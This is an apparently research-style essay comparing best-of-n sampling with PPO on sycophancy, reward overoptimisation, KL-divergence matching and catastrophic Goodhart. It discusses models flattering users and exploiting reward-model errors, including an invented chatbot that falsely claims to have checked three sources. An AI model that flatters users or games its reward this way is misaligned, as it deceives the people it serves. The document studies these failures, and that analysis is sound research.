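Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w(y)$ be the factor by which a method multiplies the response's reference probability. The new fault rate is the average of $g\,w$ over the reference policy's responses. Because the new probabilities must add up to one, the average of $w$ is 1. The change in the fault rate is therefore

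$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, w)$$

The covariance is positive when responses with the fault get larger weights, on average, than responses without it. For the tilted policy the weight is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

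For best-of-n the weight is $nQ^{n-1}$, where $Q$ is the share of reference responses that score no higher, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{(n)}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; Q^{\,n-1}\big)$$

Sycophancy therefore rises under the tilted policy if it correlates positively with the exponential of the reward, and under best-of-n if it correlates positively with a power of the reward's rank. Only the first condition depends on the size of the scores, so a reward model that gives a few flattering answers enormous scores affects the tilted policy much more than best-of-n.

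For a fault that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average weight between faulty and faultless responses, where $p$ is the reference policy's fault rate on that prompt. Shapira and colleagues infer that there is almost nothing to amplify on questions where the reference policy gives the same answer whatever the user believes, although very large weights can still make a rare fault common. They also show that under weak optimisation only the average scores matter, so the tilted policy becomes more sycophantic if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. A short training run may therefore reduce sycophancy even though a longer run with the same reward model would increase it.

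The best-of-n identity describes the actual procedure as long as no two candidates tie for the highest score, but the other identity holds only for the exact optimum, which PPO may not reach. Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n to test the predicted direction of change. They did not test the full size of the change under PPO.

### Three possible responses

An example with three responses shows how much the difference between reward rank and reward size can matter. When a user states something false, the reference policy corrects the user 50% of the time (reward 0), mildly agrees 40% of the time (reward 1), and flatters the user outright 10% of the time (reward 5).

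Best-of-4 returns a correction only if all four draws are corrections, which happens with probability $0.5^4$, or 6%. It returns flattery unless all four draws are something else, which happens with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%. It therefore returns flattery 34% of the time and mild agreement the remaining 59%. (Putting $Q = 1$ for flattery into the identity above would give 40%, because the identity assumes no ties and this example has them.) The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.53 nats.

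The tilted policy has the same divergence when $1/\beta$ is about 0.49. The reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.5, $0.4\,e^{0.49} = 0.65$ and $0.1\,e^{2.45} = 1.16$, and dividing these new values by their sum gives the last column of the table.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 50% | 6% | 22% |
| Mildly agreeing | 1 | 40% | 59% | 28% |
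| Flattering | 5 | 10% | 34% | 50% |

Best-of-4 agrees with the user 94% of the time and the tilted policy 78%. RL therefore looks safer if any agreement counts as sycophancy, but best-of-4 looks safer if only outright flattery counts, because the tilted policy flatters half the time and best-of-4 about a third of the time. Mild agreement rises from 40% to 59% under best-of-4 and falls to 28% under the tilted policy. These differences arise without any training error, so a difference in sycophancy between PPO and best-of-n would not by itself show that training had gone wrong.

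Best-of-4 would give the same results whether flattery earned a reward of 2 or 500, because it uses only the order of the rewards, whereas the tilted policy also depends on the distance between 1 and 5. With only two reward levels, policies matched on KL divergence would be identical, because the KL divergence would determine how much probability moves from the lower level to the higher one. The rewards aren't binary even in the many sycophancy tests that record only whether the model agreed, because the reward model still gives different scores to different agreeing answers.

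Matching the KL divergence from the reference policy therefore doesn't make two policies alike. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) calculates how far best-of-n is from the tilted policy, using an identity that in the notation used here is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{(n)}\|\pi_\beta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{(n)}\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{(n)}}[r] + \log Z$$

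In the three-response example, this comes to 0.23 nats, more than 40% of the distance between either policy and the reference. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that found the two policies to be asymptotically equivalent under certain conditions and with a correct reward. The example shows that this equivalence may not hold when n is small and the scores are skewed.

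### When the reward model makes huge errors

One commenter wrote that Shlegeris's reply seemed correct as long as the reward model doesn't produce scores that are far too high, or such errors are removed, for instance by clipping the scores.

Suppose the reference policy in the example also has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular string of nonsense, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 50. Best-of-4 returns the nonsense about four times in a million. The tilted policy with the same KL divergence of 0.53 nats returns it nearly 5% of the time. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, whereas the tilted policy has no such fixed limit.

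Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the general problem. They write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

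They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. These policies very rarely give an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose that the probability of scoring above $x$ is $x^{-3}$. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward and 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million adds the same reward but only about 0.00003 nats. If the tail were $e^{-x}$, which counts as light, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to one in a thousand would add about 1 nat.

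A KL penalty can't prevent this kind of failure, because the policy barely changes. Nearly all its answers are ones it gave before, so their average usefulness stays the same while their average score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Heavy-tailed error can also undermine filtering. The paper analyses a policy that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average utility of the selected responses to its unfiltered level, because nearly all of them were selected due to a large error. With light-tailed, independent errors and unbounded utility, both the KL-penalised optimum and thresholding can raise utility without limit. Heavy tails therefore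 harm both methods in the limit. At practical values of n, though, best-of-n is protected because it can make any response at most n times as likely.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. When the 7-billion-parameter Starling model scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible sequence, and later reward models may behave differently, but this evidence gives no reason to expect catastrophic Goodhart in ordinary RLHF.

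The finding doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation with both PPO and best-of-n, since light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality. Answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes may also be worse. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

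### Whether best-of-n is optimal depends on the measure

Several theoretical papers compare how much different methods improve a policy for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. In the three-response example, the tilted policy has an average reward of 2.8, compared with 2.3 for best-of-4, and no policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher average. But best-of-4 more often outscores an answer sampled from the reference policy, winning 76% of the time compared with 73% for the tilted policy, with ties counted as half.

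Best-of-n has close to the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence from the reference policy. Gui and colleagues show that the optimal policy for win rate tilts the reference policy by an exponential of the response's rank instead of its score. At the KL divergence of best-of-4 with no ties, their formulas give a win rate of 80.4% for the optimal policy and 80% for best-of-4. The largest gap, at $n = 2$, is less than one percentage point. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds a similarly small gap in examples with a limited number of possible responses.

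These results assume the reward model is correct. When it is wrong, the choice of measure matters again. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy's true reward by at least a constant times $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error. In these cases, drawing four times as many samples doubles this minimum shortfall.

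Sriraman and Block reach a conclusion more favourable to best-of-n by using win rate. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges which of two ordinary responses is better, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier lower bound depends on a small set of responses with very large true rewards. Missing them lowers the average reward a lot but hardly changes the win rate. Their variant that avoids reward hacking draws many samples and returns a random one from the top-scoring fraction, say the top eighth, instead of the highest-scoring one. No response then becomes more than about eight times as likely, however many samples one draws.

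None of these papers shows that best-of-n produces less sycophancy than PPO. If raters prefer flattery, a policy with an optimal win rate is very good at producing it. The proofs also compare best-of-n with ideal policies, not with the policies that come out of actual training runs.

A rise and fall in true quality doesn't identify the method either, because both methods might produce one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as optimisation gets stronger, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers best-of-n and, under the paper's assumptions, exponentially tilted policies.

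### Predictions that an experiment can test

Researchers can find out what the tilted policy would do without training anything. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a method that draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. As n grows, its divergence from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With enough samples, soft best-of-n therefore shows what the RLHF objective asks for, while the PPO model shows what training delivered. (Strong optimisation needs more samples, because high-scoring responses are then too rare in a small batch.)

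If Shlegeris's reply describes real training, a PPO model should be about as sycophantic as soft best-of-n at the same KL divergence, even if both differ from ordinary best-of-n. If davidad is right, the PPO model should be worse than soft best-of-n. Comparing answers with equal scores tests his mechanism more directly. On a given prompt, PPO answers that score 2.0 should be true less often than reference answers with the same score, whereas under pure reweighting the two rates would be equal. A difference would show that training did more than reweight, but a comparison with the distilled arm would still be needed to tell whether RL was responsible or any training on selected answers would have done the same.

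The equal-score test works only where the reference policy produces scores as high as the PPO model's. Participants in a related discussion noted that RL can find text more than 30 nats away from the reference distribution, which best-of-n could match only with about $10^{13}$ samples. Early checkpoints from the training run are better suited to the test because they are closer to the reference policy.

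Another experiment can test whether the size of the scores makes PPO flatter more extremely than best-of-n. Researchers can replace each score with its rank among reference responses to the same prompt and train again. According to the results of Gui and colleagues, the ideal RL policy should then nearly match best-of-n. If PPO no longer flatters more extremely, the spacing of the scores caused the difference. If the difference remains, it comes from training. Clipping only the highest scores would similarly test for huge reward errors. To find such errors, researchers can inspect answers that have extreme scores but poor independent ratings and that the PPO model gives far more than n times as often as the reference policy does.

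Each of these experiments should record both whether an answer agrees and how strongly. In the three-response example, a yes-or-no measure would make best-of-n look worse by 16 percentage points, and a measure of outright flattery would make RL look worse by about the same amount.

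## Matching the amount of optimisation

How strongly each method favours high-scoring answers depends on n in best-of-n, and mainly on the length of the run and the strength of the KL penalty in PPO. Suppose a reward model scores agreement above correction, and the reference policy agrees with a user's false claim 40% of the time. Best-of-4 then agrees 87% of the time and best-of-8 agrees 98% of the time. If a PPO model agrees 95% of the time, a researcher who tries only one value of n could find PPO more sycophantic than best-of-n or less, depending on the value chosen.

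Researchers usually measure the dose by the KL divergence from the reference policy.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The KL divergence of best-of-n is the average logarithm of its weight $nQ^{n-1}$ over the answers it returns, or $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q]$. For a returned answer, the rank $Q$ behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages $-1/n$. This gives

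$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against the reference, by the reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treated it as exact. It also proves that the true divergence can be much smaller when the reference policy often gives the same answer twice.

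The example with 40% agreement shows the problem. If there are only two possible answers, the divergence of best-of-4 is

$$0.87 \ln\frac{0.87}{0.4} + 0.13 \ln\frac{0.13}{0.6} \approx 0.48 \text{ nats,}$$

whereas the formula gives 0.64. A researcher who trusted the formula and trained a PPO model to 0.64 nats would get a model that agrees 93% of the time. It would look 6 points more sycophantic than best-of-4 only because it had received a larger dose. The gap also widens with n. However many answers one draws, the true divergence can't exceed $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, while the formula keeps rising.

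The formula is usually accurate for long answers. If no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.0005 nats for $n = 16$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. But sycophancy tests often ask for a short answer or a choice between options, where a few responses have most of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees* tested Gemma 9B on the question "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was already loose at $n$ of about 20.

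In a multiple-choice test, researchers can compute the divergence exactly from the reference policy's probabilities. For short free-text answers, *Theoretical guarantees* proposes an estimate that uses the reference probability $\varepsilon$ of the answer that best-of-n returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

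In the two-answer example this averages 0.54 nats, still too high but closer to 0.48 than the formula is.

### Estimating the divergence of a trained policy

There is no such formula for a PPO model. The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so researchers estimate it by averaging the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over a sample of the trained policy's responses. The estimate is right on average, but it can be noisy, and can even be negative if the sample happens to contain many responses that training made less likely.

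*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) measured the noise on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. With 4,000 responses for each of 512 prompts, the estimated divergence was 6.76 nats. Estimates had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats with one response per prompt and 0.05 with ten, so the log-ratios of single responses must have a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 nats. An estimate from 50 responses would have a standard error of about half a nat, and an error of that size changes the matching value of n by a factor of about 1.6.

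Training software often uses a different estimator. If $\delta$ is the log-ratio of a response or a token, the common choices are

$$k_1 = \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\delta} + \delta - 1$$

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used $k_1$, while DeepSeekMath, a model trained with GRPO, used $k_3$. Both estimators are correct on average, but $k_2$ generally isn't. For the model that agrees 93% of the time, $k_2$ averages 0.49 nats instead of 0.63.

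Sources disagree about whether $k_1$ or $k_3$ is less noisy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) says people often prefer $k_3$ because its variance is lower. Amini and colleagues found that $k_3$ was noisier. In their test with one response per prompt, it gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, and numerical instability moved even its average away from the true value.

Both can be right, because the answer depends on how far the policy has moved. In the two-answer example, if training raises agreement from 40% to 45%, single values of $k_1$ have a standard deviation of 0.10 and those of $k_3$ only 0.001. If training raises agreement to 93%, the standard deviations are 0.76 for $k_1$ and 1.31 for $k_3$. $k_3$ varies more in this case because its term $e^{-\delta}$ becomes very large when the trained policy gives the response that the reference favoured, which it now rarely does. The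 change is usually small at a single token, which suits $k_3$, but often large over a whole response.

The least noisy method in the film-review test samples a response, computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and sums these divergences to get the estimate. This cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 at one response per prompt. It takes little extra computation because the models already produce these distributions.

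Summing over positions also matters because the best-of-n formula applies to whole responses, while many training logs show an average per token. *KDRL* (2025), which trains a model towards a teacher model, divides its KL terms by the total number of tokens in the batch. A policy with 0.03 nats per token and 200 tokens per answer has a divergence of 6 nats, about the same as best-of-1,000. Comparing 0.03 with the formula would wrongly suggest that the policy had hardly moved. The average also hides the effect of longer answers. If answers grow to 400 tokens at the same rate per token, the divergence doubles to 12 nats while the logged value stays at 0.03.

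Even a correct average divergence over prompts can hide differences between types of prompt. When answers are long, best-of-n has nearly the same divergence on every prompt, whatever the scores are. A PPO model might have a divergence of 6 nats on questions of opinion and none on arithmetic. Its average over an even mixture would be 3 nats, close to best-of-64, but its divergence on the opinion questions, where flattery occurs, would be about twice that of best-of-64. Reporting the divergence separately for each type of prompt reveals this difference. The estimate should also use the same sampling temperature as the test, since changing the temperature alone changes the distribution.

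### OpenAI's overoptimisation experiment

The main evidence on how the two methods compare at a given divergence comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The synthetic comparisons used to train the proxy reward models always favoured the answer with the higher gold score. PPO ran mostly with default settings, and only one set of runs included a KL penalty.

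For each proxy, Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and looked for simple curves that fitted. They settled on

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.) The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to the starting score at twice that value of $d$, or four times the divergence. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and takes about 7.4 times the peak divergence to fall back to the start. Its formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably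 fails for very short runs.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. It also predicted gold scores well when they later ran best-of-n with 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies gave smoothly better results under both methods, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

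The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can rise and fall as the number of samples grows. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the policy's best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris and had a gold score of −0.34, although the proxy scored it far higher than "A sponge". The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

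PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Its gold score both rose and later fell at larger divergences. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO at first needed a larger gain in proxy score to reach the same gold score, and its gold score later peaked higher. The paper concludes that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

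This result also bears on the dispute between Shlegeris and davidad. No policy has a higher average proxy reward than the tilted policy at the same divergence. Best-of-n used less divergence than PPO for the same reward, so those PPO models had not reached the tilted policy. The experiment doesn't show what PPO's extra divergence consisted of, and it might have been harmless changes of style.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score about the same. So PPO runs with the same divergence can produce different policies, even within one experiment. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao, posting as leogao, guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence and that the extra steps have some odd effect. He said he had seen the same result in other environments, but not under all training settings, and trusted it less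 than the paper's other findings.

### What later work changed

*Theoretical guarantees* shows that the formula the OpenAI experiment used for the KL divergence of best-of-n can only overstate it, so the true advantage of best-of-n was at least as large as the plots showed. The paper also lists later experiments by Mudgal and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which best-of-n reached better combinations of win rate and KL divergence than KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Plain best-of-n also beat every trained model in the film-review experiment on variational best-of-n.

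Theorists have also explained part of the square-root shape. As Aminian and colleagues show, if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then the gain in average reward can't exceed

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Their proof concerns the reward, but the inequality behind it holds for any quantity with a fixed range, including a sycophancy rate. At 0.02 nats, a policy's sycophancy rate can differ from the reference's by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which any rate satisfies. Most experiments go beyond 2 nats, so giving both arms the same KL budget guarantees almost nothing about how sycophantic either can become.

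### What equal KL divergence leaves unequal

The objection to matching KL divergence is that some of it has nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and PPO happens to produce a model that always does. This habit alone adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, of divergence, about as much as best-of-270. If the researcher limits both arms to 4.6 nats, all of the divergence in best-of-n comes from selecting higher scores, while the PPO model's comes from one word. The PPO model would then look very honest only because it had hardly optimised the reward.

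Conversely, some very noticeable changes produce little divergence. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of ending its answer after each token, so that answers average 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length to 200 tokens. If nothing else about the text changes, the divergence is only 0.31 nats, less than that of best-of-3.

Gui and colleagues found this weakness in practice when they compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO. Response length varied widely between models in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. They suggest this may be because policies with the same divergence can behave very differently, and because the divergence of a language model is hard to estimate from a limited sample. An optimiser penalised on the estimate may also learn to exploit its errors. Equal KL divergence is therefore not evidence that two arms should produce responses of similar length,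 so length has to be measured separately.

### Matching by score, win rate or compute

Researchers can instead match on the proxy score, since both methods optimise it. For each value of n, they pick the PPO checkpoint with the same average score on the test prompts as best-of-n. They can then test whether reinforcement learning produces more flattery than best-of-n at the same proxy score. The choice of what to match on can reverse the result, as these invented figures show.

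| Arm | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 2.3 | 35% |
| PPO, early checkpoint | 1.84 | 1.0 | 28% |
| PPO, middle checkpoint | 6.0 | 1.8 | 33% |
| PPO, late checkpoint | 12.0 | 2.3 | 41% |

At 1.84 nats, PPO is 3 points less sycophantic than best-of-n. At a score of 1.8 it is 2 points more sycophantic, and at 2.3 it is 6 points more. If a paper reported only one of these comparisons, its conclusion about whether reinforcement learning increases sycophancy would depend on which one it reported.

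Matching on the proxy score has its own drawbacks. It doesn't control for how far PPO moved the policy to reach that score, or for any side effects of that movement. Two arms can also reach the same average differently, one through many slightly better answers and the other through a few with enormous scores. And if the reward model scores an answer only by whether it agrees with the user, two arms with the same average score must agree equally often, so the comparison can't show a difference in agreement. Matching is more informative when the score depends on many qualities, because the score can then rise with or without flattery.

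Matching on win rate avoids the first part of the averaging problem, because a win by a huge margin counts the same as a narrow one. But the win rate of best-of-n soon approaches 100%. It rises only from 98.5% to 99.9% between best-of-64 and best-of-1,000, while the KL divergence nearly doubles. With a few hundred test prompts, a researcher could easily match a PPO model to the wrong value of n.

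Two policies with the same win rate and the same KL divergence can still differ. *Theoretical guarantees* gives an example with three possible answers, which the reference policy gives 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, from least to most preferred. Best-of-4 changes these shares to 1%, 65% and 34%. The policy with the highest possible win rate at the same divergence, 0.45 nats, has shares of about 4%, 55% and 41%. Their win rates are 71.7% and 72.4%, a difference few experiments could detect. Yet if the most preferred answer were flattery, the second policy would flatter 7 percentage points more often than best-of-4.

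Researchers can also match the arms on win rates judged by people instead of by the reward model. Raters then consider the arms equally good, which suits a developer choosing between two products of similar quality. But raters who like flattery will count it as quality, so their bias will affect the match.

Equal compute is the most practical standard and the hardest to define. Gui and colleagues call comparisons between best-of-n and trained models not fully fair, because best-of-n needs n draws for every answer. PPO uses a lot of compute once, in training, and little per answer afterwards. Suppose that training takes as much compute as writing 10 million answers. If the model then answers a million prompts, the same total compute would allow best-of-11. If it answers a billion, the total would allow barely more than one draw per prompt. These figures leave out the compute used for scoring.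 The fair value of n then depends on how much the chatbot is used, which is unrelated to what reinforcement learning does to the model.

Methods can rank differently at equal compute than at equal KL divergence, even when no training takes place. *Theoretical guarantees* compares best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. If a quarter of the reference answers pass, rewind-and-repeat needs four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, while best-of-4 also needs four draws and wins 80%. But rewind-and-repeat has a KL divergence of 1.39 nats, and best-of-10, which has almost the same divergence, wins 91%.

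### Where the two arms stop overlapping

Best-of-n also can't reach the divergences that long RL runs reach. To match 20 nats, a researcher needs $\log n \approx 21$, or about 1.3 billion samples for each prompt. Matching even the film-review model, at 6.76 nats, takes about 2,300 samples per prompt. The OpenAI experiment reached 10 nats with 60,000 draws, and each further nat would have required about 2.7 times as many.

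A comparison at equal divergence therefore covers only the early part of most PPO runs. Researchers need to save checkpoints often at the start, because the policy may pass through the whole range of best-of-64 in a small part of the run. In the OpenAI experiment, the divergence of unpenalised runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a run that ends at 20 nats passes 0.64 nats (best-of-4) within the first fifth of its steps and 3.17 nats (best-of-64) about 40% of the way through.

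The limit is less severe on the other axes. Because PPO diverges much further for the same reward, a checkpoint at 20 nats may have a proxy score that best-of-n can reach with a feasible number of draws. The researcher can then compare the arms at equal score and report that their divergences differed widely. If no feasible n reaches the PPO model's score either, the researcher cannot compare the arms at that checkpoint. Extending the best-of-n curve with a fitted formula is risky for a fault such as flattery, because the OpenAI formula's success at 60,000 draws was in predicting average gold scores.

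Matching is also coarse when n is small. The formula gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2 and 0.43 for best-of-3, with nothing in between. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points out that soft best-of-n has a temperature setting that allows finer control. However, this changes the method as well as the amount of optimisation, so it is simpler to keep ordinary best-of-n and look for a PPO checkpoint close to the formula's value for each n.

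### Reporting whole curves

No single measure shows how much optimisation each arm has had, so it is safest to plot the fault rate over the whole range of optimisation against at least two measures, the KL divergence of whole responses and the proxy score. Each PPO checkpoint and each value of n gives one point on each plot. The report should also give the average length, the win rate, an independent measure of quality and the number of samples per answer for each point.

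The best-of-n curve is cheap to draw because one pool of samples can serve every value of n. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to obtain all the smaller values of n from their largest pool. Suppose that the pool for a prompt holds $N$ responses, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. If one picks n of them at random, the response in position $i$ is the best of the n with probability

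$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Averaging the fault over the pool with these weights gives the expected fault rate of best-of-$n$. Someone has to judge every response in the pool for flattery, and the estimate gets noisier as $n$ approaches $N$, because it then depends on a few top responses per prompt.

If PPO is more sycophantic than best-of-n on both plots wherever the arms overlap, the choice of axis can't explain the result. If PPO is more sycophantic at equal score but less sycophantic at equal divergence, as in the invented table, researchers should report both results and treat neither as the effect of reinforcement learning. They should also choose their main axis before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever axis supports the conclusion they want.

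## Sharing one reward model, and the problem of co-training

The amount of optimisation in the two arms is comparable only if both optimise the same scores. The basic control is to train one reward model, freeze its weights before either arm starts, and use the same copy to train the PPO policy and to pick the best-of-n answers. The experimenter then uses a separate standard to check both sets of answers for the fault.

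Even a shared reward model can favour one arm, because it is reliable only on answers similar to those that people compared when building it. Developers often co-train the reward model with the RL policy, refreshing it with comparisons of that policy's answers. Those comparisons correct the mistakes that RL exploited, but not necessarily the ones that best-of-n exploits. A reward model trained only on the reference policy's answers favours best-of-n instead, because it is least reliable on the unusual answers that RL tends to produce.

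### One exploit under different reward models

Suppose a chatbot sometimes ends an answer with "I have checked this against three sources", although it has checked nothing. Raters dislike this sentence but like real references. A reward model trained on few examples of the sentence scores it like a real reference, and ranks any answer containing it above all others. The reference policy writes the sentence once in 2,000 answers.

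The reward model's mistake can be corrected only by comparisons in which one answer contains the sentence and the other doesn't. If a share $p$ of a policy's answers contain the sentence, a share $2p(1-p)$ of comparisons between two of its answers are of this kind.

| Policy that wrote the answers | Answers with the sentence | Informative comparisons out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.05% | 10 |
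| Best-of-64 | 3.1% | 610 |
| PPO | 90% | 1,800 |
| PPO, after a longer run | 99.9% | 20 |

If the reward model is trained only on reference answers, it gets about ten informative comparisons and its mistake remains. Best-of-64 returns an answer with the sentence whenever at least one of its 64 draws contains it, which happens 3.1% of the time. PPO learns to add the sentence to 90% of answers, so it looks far worse. That difference is real for this reward model but could disappear with another one.

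Next, the developers collect 10,000 comparisons of the PPO policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which now scores the sentence low. When they run PPO again from the reference policy, the sentence almost disappears. Best-of-64 also stops returning it, but its rate of using the sentence could fall by only 3 percentage points, compared with 90 for PPO. The retrained reward model still has any mistakes that only best-of-64 had exploited.

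The same sentence could also make best-of-n look worse. Suppose the first PPO run had led to a style that never included it. The new comparisons would then contain no examples of it, so the reward model's mistake would remain. Best-of-64 would still return the sentence 3.1% of the time, while a PPO run continued from the earlier policy would probably never produce it.

The last row of the table shows a limit of refreshing. Once nearly every answer contains the sentence, comparing two answers from the same policy reveals almost nothing about that sentence. Comparing answers from different policies avoids this problem.

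### Evidence that the source of the comparisons matters

The reference-only bias may have affected one of the earliest comparisons of the two methods. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a web browser, then optimised them against the same reward model with both RL and best-of-n. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's 68% of the time, and the RL model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. Most of the reward model's training data came from the supervised model and from best-of-n, which the paper suggests may have made the reward model more robust to best-of-n than to RL. Other possible reasons it gives include best-of-64's extra computation, its chance to visit many more websites, and the tuning that RL needs. The 10-point gap therefore can't be attributed to the optimiser alone.

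A reward model trained on ordinary answers isn't always reliable for best-of-n either. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied best-of-n to a small Llama model. Its accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical answers that the reward model scores unreliably. By the formula for long answers, best-of-512 has a KL divergence of only 5.2 nats, which many RL runs exceed.

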